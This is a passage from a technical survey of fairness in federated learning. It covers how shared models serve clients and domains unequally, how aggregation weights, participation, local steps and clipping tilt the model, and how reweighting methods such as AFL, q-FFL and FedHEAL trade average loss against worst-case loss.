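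The federated detector's AUC was still 0.995, so it ranked nearly all anomalies above nearly all normal behaviour. But its scores had shifted, and about half of the anomalies now fell below the cutoff. The scores had also become less accurate as probabilities.

The AUC limits how many anomalies the detector would miss with a better cutoff, because the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of missed anomalies can never exceed 1 − AUC, which is 0.005 here. If the cutoff allowed false alarms on 5% of normal cases, the detector would miss at most 10% of the anomalies. This limit applies to all devices together, so the detector could miss a larger share on medical devices. But much of the gap looks like a threshold problem, which each client might be able to fix by choosing its own cutoff, without changing how the server combines models. Either label skew or domain skew could have shifted the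 scores, and the reported figures do not show which.

Performance can also differ widely between hospitals without any federated training. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, which sent 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans to 32 hospitals on six continents. Developers had trained the models on pooled scans, so federated aggregation cannot explain the gaps. The challenge measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. Identical outlines score 1, and human experts score about 0.83 against each other.

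The best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most hospitals but did worse at several others. Scores varied much more between hospitals than between the top models, and individual failures occurred both at hospitals that had supplied training scans and at those that had not. Domain skew from different scanners and patients is a plausible cause, but the hospitals shared too little information about their scans for Zenk and colleagues to trace it. Faulty reference outlines are another possible cause. The organisers found major errors in 125 of the 1,201 test cases they inspected (10.4%), although removing these did not change the results significantly.

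Phones are a purer case of domain skew, because different cameras and image-processing software turn the same scene into different pictures. *HeteroSwitch* (2024) treats each device type as a domain and proposes a method that relies partly on varying the image processing during training. The method reduced the variance of accuracy across device types by 79.5%, equivalent to a 55% reduction in standard deviation. This suggests that differences between devices caused much of the spread, but a relative reduction does not show how large the original gap was.

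### Whether the shared model beats the client's own

A client can check whether joining pays by comparing the shared model with local-only training, without knowing how the others fare. Theory predicts who should gain. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) defines a client's federation gain as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest error that any method could guarantee using the client's own data, and the denominator is the error of the federated model, so joining pays if the ratio is above 1. When the same rule links inputs to outputs at every client, the gain is at least of the order of

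min(N/n_j, N/d),

where N is the total number of examples, n_j is the number that client j holds and d is the dimension of the model. A client with 1% of the data could thus cut its error by a factor of very roughly 100, provided that the total is also at least 100 times d. The gain shrinks as the clients' rules diverge. Small clients should therefore gain most, while a large client with unusual data may lose.

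Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated and local models on the same test patients at each hospital, using data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Averaged over hospitals, federation raised the AUC by 0.002 for logistic regression and 0.060 for a small neural network, both trained with FedAvg, and by 0.053 for a random forest, for which the server combined decision trees from all hospitals. Hospitals with fewer than 500 patients had most of the clear gains. At the two largest hospitals, the local logistic regression and neural network were slightly better than the federated ones. The largest drop in AUC from federation was 0.088 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.153), for the neural network at one hospital.

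The evidence for any single hospital is weaker, because most hospitals' intervals included zero. The largest gain, 0.368, came from the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients. Only a fifth of them, about 17 people, were used for testing, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.09 to 0.63. Wichmann and colleagues also did little tuning, which may have hurt local models trained on few patients.

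Small hospitals also gained most in two other studies. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compares models that estimate angles of the lower spine. For the slope of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, two hospitals with many images had mean errors of 5.87 and 6.51 degrees with their own models, and FedAvg lowered these to 5.05 and 4.87. For two hospitals with few images, FedAvg lowered the errors from 11.14 and 16.49 degrees to 5.42 and 6.93. *Exploring the limits of localization* covers kidney injury in a national network of hospitals that share surgical data. A federated model beat the single-hospital model at the vast majority of hospitals and helped most where there were few cases.

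The intensive care study is the main counterexample, since the federated model performed worse than the local one at all five sites. This may be partly because each site had enough patients to train a reasonable model alone. Even Augsburg, the smallest, had 1,783 patients, more than twice the average of about 810 per hospital in Brazil.

Federation can also lower performance for a well-served client while improving it for others. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities* covers three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. After federation, the AUC for predicting COVID-19 deaths fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in Taipei, while the scores in Hsinchu and Yunlin improved. However, their earlier scores appear to come from the Taipei model rather than from models of their own. If so, the comparison does not show that these two branches gained by joining.

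Which clients benefit may depend on when training stops. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* reports that further rounds of FedAvg improved the model at some of the study's three sites and worsened it at others. The researchers chose 50 rounds as a compromise.

The benchmark evidence for training alone depends on how many clients share a domain. Wu and colleagues gave each of the four PACS domains to one client and compared 100 passes of separate training with 100 rounds of FedAvg. They cite the advantage of separate training as the reason for keeping domain-specific networks. In several domains, particularly Sketch, the separately trained networks also produced features that distinguished the classes more clearly. But with one client per domain, a client that trains alone loses no examples from its own domain. In their main PACS experiment, four to six clients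 share each domain, and each client holds 156 images on average. These clients would lose more by training alone, and might do best in a federation with similar clients.

In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) tested whether 20 US states would benefit from joining a federation, with each state acting as a client with census data on people's incomes. They focused on group fairness, measured by the gap between the sexes, or between married and unmarried people, in how often a model predicts a high income. They compared local logistic regressions with three federated methods that reduce such gaps. Compared with ordinary local models, joining improved accuracy for very few states. Compared with local models that also reduced the gaps, more states gained accuracy than gained fairness, and for most states a local correction reduced the gap more than joining did.

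These results are weak evidence about plain FedAvg, because every federated method also had to reduce disparities. The researchers had also removed examples to make the states' data more biased. With up to 20,000 training examples, each state could probably fit a simple model well on its own. Still, their recommendation that clients train a local model for comparison also applies to accuracy. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason for checking at the client: a shared model can look fair on average at the server while discrimination persists at individual clients.

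### Whether poorly served clients leave or produce worse data

Unequal performance may reinforce itself in two ways. Chen and colleagues argue that poorly served clients leave and take their data with them. In *Anti-Matthew FL*, Gao, Yao and Wei argue that a poorly served client's data can deteriorate even if it stays. They call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. In their hypothetical example, hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and those with plenty of data dominate the training, so the model fits a poorer hospital badly. The poorer hospital then makes worse diagnoses and collects worse data, which widens the gap further.

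The studies above give good evidence for the first step of both versions, since they show that shared models serve some clients worse than others, and some worse than those clients' own models would. The later steps have almost no direct evidence. Gao and colleagues offer the hospital example as motivation and do not measure it. Like Chen and colleagues, Corbucci and colleagues state that dissatisfied clients lose motivation but simulate clients that cannot leave. They also note that participation is sometimes compulsory, in which case a dissatisfied client may be unable to leave.

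Comparisons with local models suggest that the clients with most reason to leave are often not the worst served. Small hospitals may get poor predictions from the shared model, but their own models are usually even worse. In the intensive care study, leaving would raise the AUC by 0.04 for the eICU hospitals, where the federated model performed best, and by 0.03 for Augsburg, where it performed worst. Taipei, which lost 0.06, started with an excellent model of its own. If such clients leave, the small ones lose the data that helped them. Levelling down could therefore encourage the departures that hurt small clients most.

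The effect of a hospital leaving also depends on the size of the federation. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, each additional hospital improved the shared model by less than the one before, so a large network might lose one hospital with little effect on average performance. The loss could still be serious for a small hospital whose data resembles that of the hospital that left.

Whether a poor model spoils a client's data probably depends on where the labels come from. A registry records whether a patient died within a year regardless of what any model predicted. But if radiologists start from a model's outline of a tumour and correct it, errors they miss could end up in the next round of training data. The hospital studies here can't test this because they use records that existed before the model did. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi criticise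 the field more broadly for optimising narrow measures such as equal performance and overlooking how harms arise over the life of a system. To test the feedback argument, researchers would need to follow a working federation for several years, recording each client's accuracy with the shared model and with its own model, the quality of its new labels, and whether it stayed in the federation.

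## How aggregation weights tilt the shared model toward some domains

FedAvg minimises a weighted average of the clients' losses, so the weights determine whose errors count most. A domain's weight is the sum of its clients' aggregation weights, p_k. If one model cannot fit every domain at once, a domain with little weight gets a worse fit. The effective weights can differ from p_k because some clients miss rounds, some train for more steps than others, and privacy protection shortens long updates.

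### Two domains and one parameter

Suppose that the model is a single number w and that two domains have the losses

F_1(w) = w²/2 and F_2(w) = (w − 1)²/2.

The first domain is best served by w = 0 and the second by w = 1. With weight p on the first, the weighted loss is p w²/2 + (1 − p)(w − 1)²/2. Its slope is w − (1 − p), which is zero at w = 1 − p. At that point the first domain has a loss of (1 − p)²/2 and the second a loss of p²/2, so

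F_2 / F_1 = (p / (1 − p))².

With p = 0.8, the optimum is w = 0.2, and the losses are 0.02 for the first domain and 0.32 for the second. The first domain has four times the weight of the second and one sixteenth of its loss. At p = 0.9, the second domain's loss is 81 times the first's, and at p = 0.5 both losses are 0.125.

In this example, the domains compete for a single parameter. A neural network has millions. If some setting of them minimised both losses, it would also minimise every weighted average of the two, so the weights would not affect the best model. The weights matter more when the network is small or the domains differ strongly. They also matter when training stops early, because the model learns a low-weight domain more slowly.

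### One domain that differs from the rest

Equal weights close the loss gap between two domains, but they may not do so among more domains when some resemble each other. For example, suppose four domains have losses (w − e)²/2 with optima e at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The equally weighted loss is lowest at the mean of the optima, w = 0.325, where the domains' losses are 0.053, 0.025, 0.008 and 0.228. The outlier's loss is more than four times the next largest because the three similar domains together hold three quarters of the weight and pull the model toward their optima.

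The highest loss in any domain is minimized at w = 0.5, where the first and last domains both have a loss of 0.125. Reaching this point would require giving the outlier 44% of the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other domains. The average loss would rise from 0.078 to 0.094. Methods that give more weight to clients with high loss make this kind of trade-off.

### Weighting by samples, clients or domains

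With the standard weights p_k = n_k/n, a domain's weight is its share of all training examples, which depends on how many clients it has and how much data each one holds. If every client counts equally, a domain's weight is its share of the clients. In the Digits experiment of Wang, Shen and colleagues, a random draw gave MNIST 3 of the 20 clients, USPS 6, SVHN 6 and SYN 5. Equal client weights would give these domains 15%, 30%, 30% and 25% of the total weight.

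Chen and colleagues argue that both schemes are biased. Weighting by sample count keeps the model from learning enough about domains with few examples, while equal weighting puts too much emphasis on clients with few examples. Neither accounts for how diverse the domains are, so FedHEAL uses distance-based weights.

Chen and colleagues are right that neither sample weighting nor equal client weighting is neutral. Sample weighting gives every image the same influence, which suits the aim of getting as many images right as possible but not the aim of serving every domain equally well. The main drawback of equal client weighting is noise, since a client with 70 images gives a poor estimate of what its domain needs and a higher weight amplifies the error.

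A third scheme gives each of Q domains a weight of 1/Q and divides it among the domain's clients. It fits the usual benchmark measure, the mean accuracy over domains, but it requires knowing which client belongs to which domain. This is known in a simulation, but in a real federation the server might have to estimate the groups. Wu and colleagues do this by having clients send a compact summary of how their images vary and grouping clients with similar summaries. This produced four groups on each of their benchmarks, matching the number of domains.

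The boundaries between domains are also a choice. If the server in the four-domain example treated the three similar domains as one, the outlier would get half the weight and the model would settle at w = 0.55. The outlier's loss would drop to 0.101, and the domain with its optimum at 0 would then have the highest loss, 0.151.

An experiment by Wang, Shen and colleagues indicates how much these choices matter. Their rule for client weights is

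p_k ∝ σ(α n_k/n − β d_k), where d_k = √(C/2) · |n_k/n − 1/Q|.

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the number of labels, α is 1 and β is 0.4. The rule uses the number of domains but not which domain a client belongs to. The logistic function changes little over the narrow range of its inputs, so the clients get almost equal weights. Their test of this rule on its own is therefore close to a comparison of sample weighting with equal client weighting. In the table, the shares of weight follow from the dataset sizes, the allocation of clients and the formula, and the accuracies are those they measured.

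| Benchmark | Domain | Clients | Share by samples | Share under the rule | FedAvg accuracy | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech | Caltech | 3 | 53% | 32% | 59.82 | 60.25 |
| Office-Caltech | Amazon | 2 | 30% | 21% | 65.26 | 65.79 |
| Office-Caltech | Webcam | 2 | 9% | 19% | 51.72 | 54.39 |
| Office-Caltech | DSLR | 3 | 7% | 28% | 46.67 | 50.33 |
| PACS | Photo | 2 | 13% | 19% | 60.98 | 61.28 |
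| PACS | Art | 3 | 24% | 29% | 52.49 | 57.64 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 2 | 18% | 20% | 74.63 | 75.71 |
| PACS | Sketch | 3 | 45% | 31% | 77.46 | 79.09 |

DSLR's weight almost quadrupled, but its accuracy rose by less than 4 points, or about one image if the test set has 30. Caltech, Amazon and Sketch lost roughly 30 to 40% of their weight, yet their accuracy still rose slightly. The domains with the lowest accuracy improved most on both benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but large changes in weight produced small changes in accuracy.

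### Clients that miss rounds

A client has zero weight in any round it misses, whether because the server did not select it or because it lost its connection (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*). Random selection need not tilt the model, however. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two schemes that keep the expected weights at p_k. The server can draw clients with probability p_k and average them equally, or draw them uniformly and rescale their weights.

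The tilt arises when some clients are available more often than others. Phones differ in battery level, usage and network coverage, and Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* that clients in some time zones may be entirely absent at certain hours. If these differences coincide with domains, for example because one region has different cameras or weather, they change the domains' weights.

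Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, work out the weights for a server that takes a plain average of whichever clients respond. If q(A) is the probability that exactly the group A responds, and |A| is its size, then client i has the weight

p_i = Σ q(A) / |A|, summed over all groups A that contain i.

For convex losses, training provably converges to the minimum of Σ p_i F_i, even if the weights p_i are unknown.

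*FedeRage* (2026) gives an example with five clients, three of which participate with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. FedAvg overfitted to the three frequent clients. If the clients respond independently, the formula gives each frequent client a weight of 30% and each rare client 4.5%, instead of 20% for everyone. The frequent clients together have 91% of the weight.

Xiang and colleagues use two clients with quadratic losses and optima at 0 and 100, so the best model under equal weights is 50. If the first client is available in 90% of rounds and the second in 30%, the formula gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, and the model settles at about 18 on average. The second client's loss is then more than 20 times the first's.

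Rahimi and Kalogerias argue that plain averaging naturally solves the objective with these weights, and they evaluate their experiments with that objective. Their argument usefully describes the algorithm, but it does not justify the outcome for rarely available clients, whose weight is low because of batteries and networks, not because anyone decided that their errors matter less.

The server can correct the weights if it knows how often each client takes part. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) describes this as a common approach, in which the server either knows the participation probabilities or learns them during training. However, a client that appears in 5% of rounds needs 20 times its normal weight when it appears, so a few rounds with few examples can substantially change the whole model.

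### Clients that take more steps

Even if every client takes part in every round, the number of local steps acts as a hidden weight. Suppose that the learning rate is small. A client that takes τ steps then moves about τ times as far as it would in one step, and the server averages these movements. The shared model stops changing when the movements cancel out, which happens when

Σ_k p_k τ_k ∇F_k(w) = 0,

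where ∇F_k is the gradient, or slope, of client k's loss. This is the condition for the minimum of Σ_k p_k τ_k F_k, whereas the intended objective is Σ_k p_k F_k. The effective weight of client k is therefore proportional to p_k τ_k. Wang, Liu and colleagues proved this for quadratic losses and extended it to general ones. They call the problem objective inconsistency.

In the usual set-up, each client makes the same number of passes over its data, so its number of steps is proportional to n_k. Its weight is also proportional to n_k, so its effective weight is proportional to n_k². If each domain in the two-domain example has one client, with 80% and 20% of the data, the effective weights become 94% and 6%, and the ratio between the losses rises from 16 to 256.

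The square is an extreme case that holds only for small learning rates, because a client near its own optimum barely moves in further steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the larger client in the example covers 91% of the distance to its optimum in its 240 steps each round, and the smaller one covers 45% in its 60 steps. Relative to that distance, the larger client's update is about twice as long as the smaller one's, rather than four times, and the ratio of the losses is about 65. If both clients trained until they reached their own optima, the effective weights would return to p_k.

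How a domain's data are divided among clients also matters. Under the n_k² rule, a domain with 1,600 images at one client has four times the effective weight of one with the same number spread evenly over four clients. Computing speed can have a similar effect, because faster devices take more steps if every round lasts a fixed time. Where each phone model counts as a domain, as in *HeteroSwitch*, the newest phones might pull the shared model toward their own images.

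Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated 30 clients with quadratic losses, each taking between 1 and 96 local steps. FedAvg converged to a point away from the true optimum, even when the number of steps varied randomly between rounds. Their remedy, FedNova, divides each client's update by its number of steps before averaging. This removes the tilt caused by unequal steps but leaves the weights p_k unchanged, so a domain with few examples still has little influence on the shared model.

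*Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) finds that unequal communication and unequal computation distort the objective through different mechanisms, so correcting for missed rounds would not by itself correct for unequal numbers of local steps.

### Clipping long updates for privacy

A model update can reveal information about the data behind it. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee against this. In its client-level version, nobody who sees the results can tell with confidence whether a particular client took part. To provide the guarantee, the system first limits the length of each update and then adds random noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, study the first step, in which an update Δ_k becomes

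clip(Δ_k, c) = Δ_k · min(1, c / ‖Δ_k‖).

Clipping leaves updates shorter than the threshold c unchanged and scales longer ones down to length c. A client with a longer update effectively has an aggregation weight of p_k c/‖Δ_k‖ instead of p_k.

Clients that take many steps tend to send long updates, and so do clients whose data the shared model fits badly. Clipping counteracts the tilt toward the first group, but it also reduces the influence of the second, which needs it most. In the four-domain example with equal weights, suppose each client's update runs from the shared model to the client's own optimum and is clipped to a length of 0.3. The model then settles at w = 0.2, instead of 0.325 without clipping. The outlier's loss rises from 0.228 to 0.320, which is 16 times the next largest loss.

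Zhang and colleagues show that, for a single parameter, clipping is equivalent to replacing each client's loss with a Huber loss, which grows quadratically near the client's optimum and linearly further away. Statisticians use such losses to limit the influence of outliers, and here the outlier may be a neglected domain.

Clipping can also help. In a three-client example by Zhang and colleagues, the best model is x = 0, but FedAvg settles at 13/9 if every client trains to its own optimum. With clipping, it settles at 2/3. The client with its optimum at 4 loses influence, and the worst-served client's loss falls from 46.7 to 12.5.

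Zhang and colleagues' experiments set the threshold at half the average update length and added no noise. With AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, clipping lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs by 4.83% when the clients had similar data and by 7.30% when they did not. On EMNIST characters, the drops were 0.19% and 3.60%. Clipping thus reduced accuracy more when clients' data differed, though Zhang and colleagues found that it often did little harm, partly because some networks produce similar updates at all clients. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show which clients lost accuracy.

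In a finer-grained version, each client clips the gradient of every training example. In *FedFDP*, Ling, Fu and colleagues (2024) multiply each gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖), where C is the limit, and note that both clipping and noise can affect fairness between clients. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients, so clipping would probably shrink a poorly fitted domain's gradients the most in this version too. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) adds that clients clip without knowing the global gradient, which can change the direction of the combined step as well as its length.

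### Whether the largest domain wins

Aggregation weights did not decide which domain the shared model served best in the Digits results. USPS was the best-served domain, at 93.25%, although its clients had few images and therefore little weight. The standard USPS training set has only 7,291 images, compared with 60,000 for MNIST and 73,257 for SVHN. Chen and colleagues gave each domain five clients and each client 1% of its domain's images, so a USPS client had about 73 images, an MNIST client 600 and an SVHN client 733. USPS therefore had at most 5% of the weight, and less than 1% under the n_k² rule.

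In the allocation used by Wang, Shen and colleagues, domains with larger weights also did not always have higher accuracy. SVHN had twice as many clients as MNIST and about 2.4 times its weight by samples, but FedAvg reached 96.04% on MNIST and 88.04% on SVHN. On PACS, Sketch had the largest weight and the highest accuracy, which fits the weighting explanation, but Art had the second-largest weight and the lowest accuracy.

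SYN did worst in both Digits experiments, although it had as many clients as the other domains in one and five of the 20 clients in the other. Its weight by samples is less certain because collections of synthetic digits differ in size. If the SYN collection was small, its weight may have been as low as that of USPS, but USPS did not fail despite its low weight, so a low weight alone does not make a domain fail.

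Wu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment comes closer to a controlled test, because the four domains have almost the same number of images. The ten clients hold an average of 618 images each, or nearly all of the roughly 6,330 training images in total, so each domain has between 22% and 26% of the weight by samples unless clients share images. FedAvg's accuracy still ranged from 50.98% on sketches to 75.13% on real photographs. The effective weights may have been less equal, since the clients hold between 400 and 1,600 images and take different numbers of steps.

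Similarity between domains is one rival explanation. MNIST and USPS both contain handwritten digits, so training on MNIST probably also improves accuracy on USPS, just as training on each of the three neighbouring domains in the four-domain example helps the other two. USPS would then benefit from MNIST's weight as well as its own. Removing the MNIST clients and checking whether accuracy on USPS falls would test this directly, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang, Shen and colleagues report doing so.

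Some domains may also be harder. Chen and colleagues ran seven training methods, each alone and in combination with three fairness methods that change the weights, the updates or both. Accuracy on SYN stayed between 39.87% and 48.67% in all 28 cases. If a low weight were the main reason for SYN's low accuracy, the fairness methods should have raised that accuracy further.

Difficulty does not fully explain the low accuracy on SYN either. With the same ResNet-10 and the same allocation of clients, the full method of Wang, Shen and colleagues, which also corrects the network's features during local training, reached 67.69% on SYN. That is almost 17 points more than FedAvg, so at least that much of the shortfall came from the training procedure. But SYN was still the worst domain by 23 points, as one would expect if it is also harder than the others.

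Low accuracy on some domains may also come from the final classifier. Wu and colleagues fixed the feature-extraction layers and trained only the classifier, in two ways. On Office-Caltech, accuracy on DSLR was 36.67% when the clients trained the classifier by federated averaging and 76.67% when the server trained it on features the clients had uploaded. The features therefore contained enough information to recognise most DSLR images, but the first classifier did not use it. This doesn't rule out a role for aggregation weights, because the clients had blended average features from every domain into their uploads, which may have given a small domain such as DSLR more influence.

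## Reweighting clients to protect the worst served

When one network cannot fit every domain equally well, the server can shift the shared model toward a neglected domain by raising the aggregation weights of that domain's clients. To do so, it needs a signal of which clients the model serves badly. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) and q-FFL use the clients' losses, and FedHEAL uses the length of their updates. F2DC, the method of Wang, Shen and colleagues, uses only the amount of data each client holds.

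### Minimising the highest loss

Standard aggregation weights each client by how much data it has, so the model is fit to a population with the clients mixed in those proportions. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue that the people who later use the model may form a very different mixture. In their example, technical users make up 70% of the owners of an expensive phone but only 5% of the owners of other phones. A federation that mostly reaches expensive phones would fit its model mainly to technical users, although most phone owners are not technical.

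AFL therefore trains for the least favourable mixture:

min_w max_λ Σ_k λ_k F_k(w),

where the λ_k are non-negative weights that sum to 1. The sum is linear in λ, so the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, and AFL amounts to minimising the highest loss of any client. In the earlier example with two domains, whose optima are 0 and 1, FedAvg with a weight of 0.8 on the first domain settles at w = 0.2, where the second domain has 16 times the loss of the first. AFL settles at w = 0.5, where both losses are 0.125.

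In each step of the algorithm, the server moves w a little in the direction that lowers the current weighted loss. It then raises every λ_k by a step size times client k's loss, and shifts the weights so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. With a step size of 0.5, the losses of 0.02 and 0.32 at FedAvg's solution would raise the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.81 and 0.36. Subtracting 0.085 from each gives 0.725 and 0.275, and the model then starts moving toward w = 0.275. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of the model averaged over T steps approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/√T. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

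Putting most of the weight on one client makes the model depend on few examples. Mohri and colleagues measure how far the weights are from the data shares with

χ² = Σ_k (λ_k − n_k/n)² / (n_k/n),

and their bound on the loss on new data loosens as χ² grows. If one client has all the weight, the bound is about as loose as for a model trained on that client's examples alone. As *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out, this gives weak guarantees for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each. Many simulated clients in the domain-skew benchmarks hold even fewer.

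One remedy in the original paper is to group clients into domains and weight the domains instead, which suits domain skew if the server knows the groups. The other is to subtract a penalty μχ² from the objective, where μ sets the penalty's strength, to keep the weights closer to the data shares. In the two-domain example, μ = 0.08 moves the solution from w = 0.5 to w = 0.35, where the losses are 0.061 and 0.211.

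Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census records of 32,561 people. They treated the 413 people with a doctorate as one domain and everyone else as the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training objective | Doctorate | No doctorate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all examples | 69.61 | 82.24 | 82.10 |
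| AFL | 71.53 | 80.20 | 80.10 |
| Loss on people with a doctorate only | 73.58 | 53.12 | 53.35 |

AFL closed about half of the gap between the ordinary model and the model trained only on people with a doctorate. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, it would correctly classify about 2 more of the 127 people with a doctorate than the ordinary model would, and about 200 fewer of the others. That is a large number of added errors for a small gain, and nothing in AFL's objective limits them, because the objective depends only on the highest loss.

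AFL made a similar trade-off on text. The researchers trained a language model on documents and conversations and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. AFL lowered perplexity on documents, the worse-served domain, from 96.98 to 86.33, but raised it on conversations from 62.50 to 78.48. On images of three kinds of clothing, however, AFL raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, from 71.2% to 74.5% without lowering overall accuracy.

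### Weighting clients by a power of their loss

Li and colleagues considered AFL too rigid and proposed q-FFL, in which a parameter q sets how strongly training favours clients with high losses. They adapted the idea from wireless networks, where operators trade total throughput against even service. The objective is

f_q(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1).

The gradient of the q-FFL objective is Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^q ∇F_k(w), so client k's effective weight is p_k F_k(w)^q. If two clients hold the same amount of data and one has twice the loss, it gets 2^q times the weight. The weights change during training as the losses change. With q = 0 the objective is the same as FedAvg's, and as q grows the solution approaches AFL's.

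In the two-domain example the slope is zero when

0.8 (w²/2)^q w = 0.2 ((1 − w)²/2)^q (1 − w),

which simplifies to w/(1 − w) = (0.25)^(1/(2q+1)). The table gives the solution for several values of q. The last column weights the two losses by 0.8 and 0.2, as FedAvg does.

| q | w | Loss of first domain | Loss of second domain | Ratio | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 16 | 0.080 |
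| 1 | 0.386 | 0.075 | 0.188 | 2.5 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 1.7 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.469 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 1.3 | 0.116 |
| Very large (AFL) | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |

Raising q from 0 to 1 reduces the second domain's loss by about two thirds as much as AFL does, while increasing the average loss by about two fifths as much.

Clients cannot simply run ordinary local training on F_k^(q+1), because the power of an average over examples is not itself an average over examples. The training method, q-FedAvg, therefore has clients train on their ordinary loss and rescales the results:

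1. The server picks a group of clients, client k with probability p_k, and sends them the shared model w.
2. Each client records the loss F_k(w) of the model it received, trains for several passes over its data and obtains its own model w_k.
3. The client computes u_k = L(w − w_k), where L is a constant that the researchers infer from the best step size for q = 0. It sends the server Δ_k = F_k(w)^q u_k and h_k = q F_k(w)^(q−1) ‖u_k‖² + L F_k(w)^q.
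4. The server sets w_new = w − Σ_k Δ_k / Σ_k h_k.

The factor F_k(w)^q in Δ_k gives clients with high losses more influence. Raising a loss to a power changes how steep it is, so the denominator adjusts the step size to compensate. Without it, the researchers would have to search for a new step size at every q. When q = 0, h_k equals L and the server's formula reduces to a plain average of the chosen clients' models.

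In the example, suppose that four clients belong to the first domain and one to the second, all five take part, each trains to its own optimum, and q and L are 1. At w = 0.2, each first-domain client sends Δ = 0.004 and h = 0.06, and the second-domain client sends Δ = −0.256 and h = 0.96. The sums are −0.24 and 1.2, so the model moves to 0.2 + 0.24/1.2 = 0.4, whereas FedAvg would have stayed at 0.2. The next round brings the model to 0.387, almost exactly the solution in the table.

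### What loss-based weights achieved

In 2020, Li and colleagues reported results for small models on four datasets. The variance of accuracy across clients fell by 35% on synthetic data, 84% on data from roadside vehicle sensors, 27% on tweets labelled by sentiment and 34% on the roles in Shakespeare's plays, while average accuracy stayed about the same. The average reduction in variance was 45%, or 32% without the vehicle data. The standard deviation fell by an average of 28% across all four datasets.

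The worst-served clients gained most. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients rose from 18.8% to 31.1% on the synthetic data and from 15.9% to 23.0% on the tweets. The best q ranged from 0.001 for Shakespeare to 5 for the vehicle sensors, so a federation can't copy the value from another study. Li and colleagues suggest training with several values in parallel and comparing the models on validation data. Each client could also choose its own model from the set, but the federation would then no longer have one shared model.

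Li and colleagues also repeated two of the AFL experiments. Accuracy on people with a doctorate was 69.9% with q = 0, 73.0% with AFL and 74.4% with q-FFL at the larger of two values of q. On shirts it was 66.0%, 71.4% and 74.7%. Surprisingly, q-FFL beat AFL on the worst-served group, which AFL is designed to protect. They found that AFL needed more rounds, and suspect this is because its objective changes abruptly when a different client becomes the worst served. AFL's results also varied more between the five runs, by 2.2 points on doctorates and 4.2 on shirts, so its disadvantage may partly be noise.

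A simpler alternative is to give every client the same weight. In the same study, this made accuracy more even across clients than q-FFL did on the training data, but less even on the test data. This is probably because fixed weights keep pushing the model to fit clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL lowers a client's weight once its loss is small. The same mechanism could work against q-FFL in larger networks. If a network has nearly memorised a small client's training images, the client's loss is low and it gets little weight, even if the model does badly on its new images.

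None of these datasets is a standard benchmark for domain skew. Chen and colleagues later ran AFL and q-FFL on Digits and Office-Caltech as baselines for their own method. On Office-Caltech, q-FFL cut the standard deviation across domains to 5.73, from 11.13 under FedAvg. Webcam, the worst-served domain, gained 6 points and DSLR gained 7, but Amazon lost 13 and Caltech lost 5, and the mean fell by 1 point. AFL cut the standard deviation to 7.84 and raised the mean by half a point, but Webcam gained only 3 points and Amazon lost 8.

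The effects were much smaller on Digits. Both methods raised accuracy on SYN from about 41% to 44%. Chen and colleagues combined them with seven training methods, and neither changed the standard deviation by more than 2.3 points in any combination.

### Weighting by the length of the update

Chen and colleagues object that giving more weight to a client with a high loss does not guarantee a large gain in its accuracy. They argue that the distance its model moves during local training is a better guide, because it indicates how badly the shared model fits the client's domain and how much room there is to improve.

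FedHEAL's target is a shared model that is equally far from every client's model. If w_k is the model that client k returns, the server would look for

U* = argmin_U Var( ‖U − w_1‖², …, ‖U − w_M‖² ),

where U must be a weighted average of the w_k with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the earlier example with four domains, whose optima are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, suppose that each client trains to its domain's optimum. The target is then w = 0.53, compared with 0.325 under equal weights and 0.5 if the server minimises the highest loss. The outlier's loss falls from 0.228 to 0.110, and the domain at 0 becomes the worst served, with a loss of 0.142.

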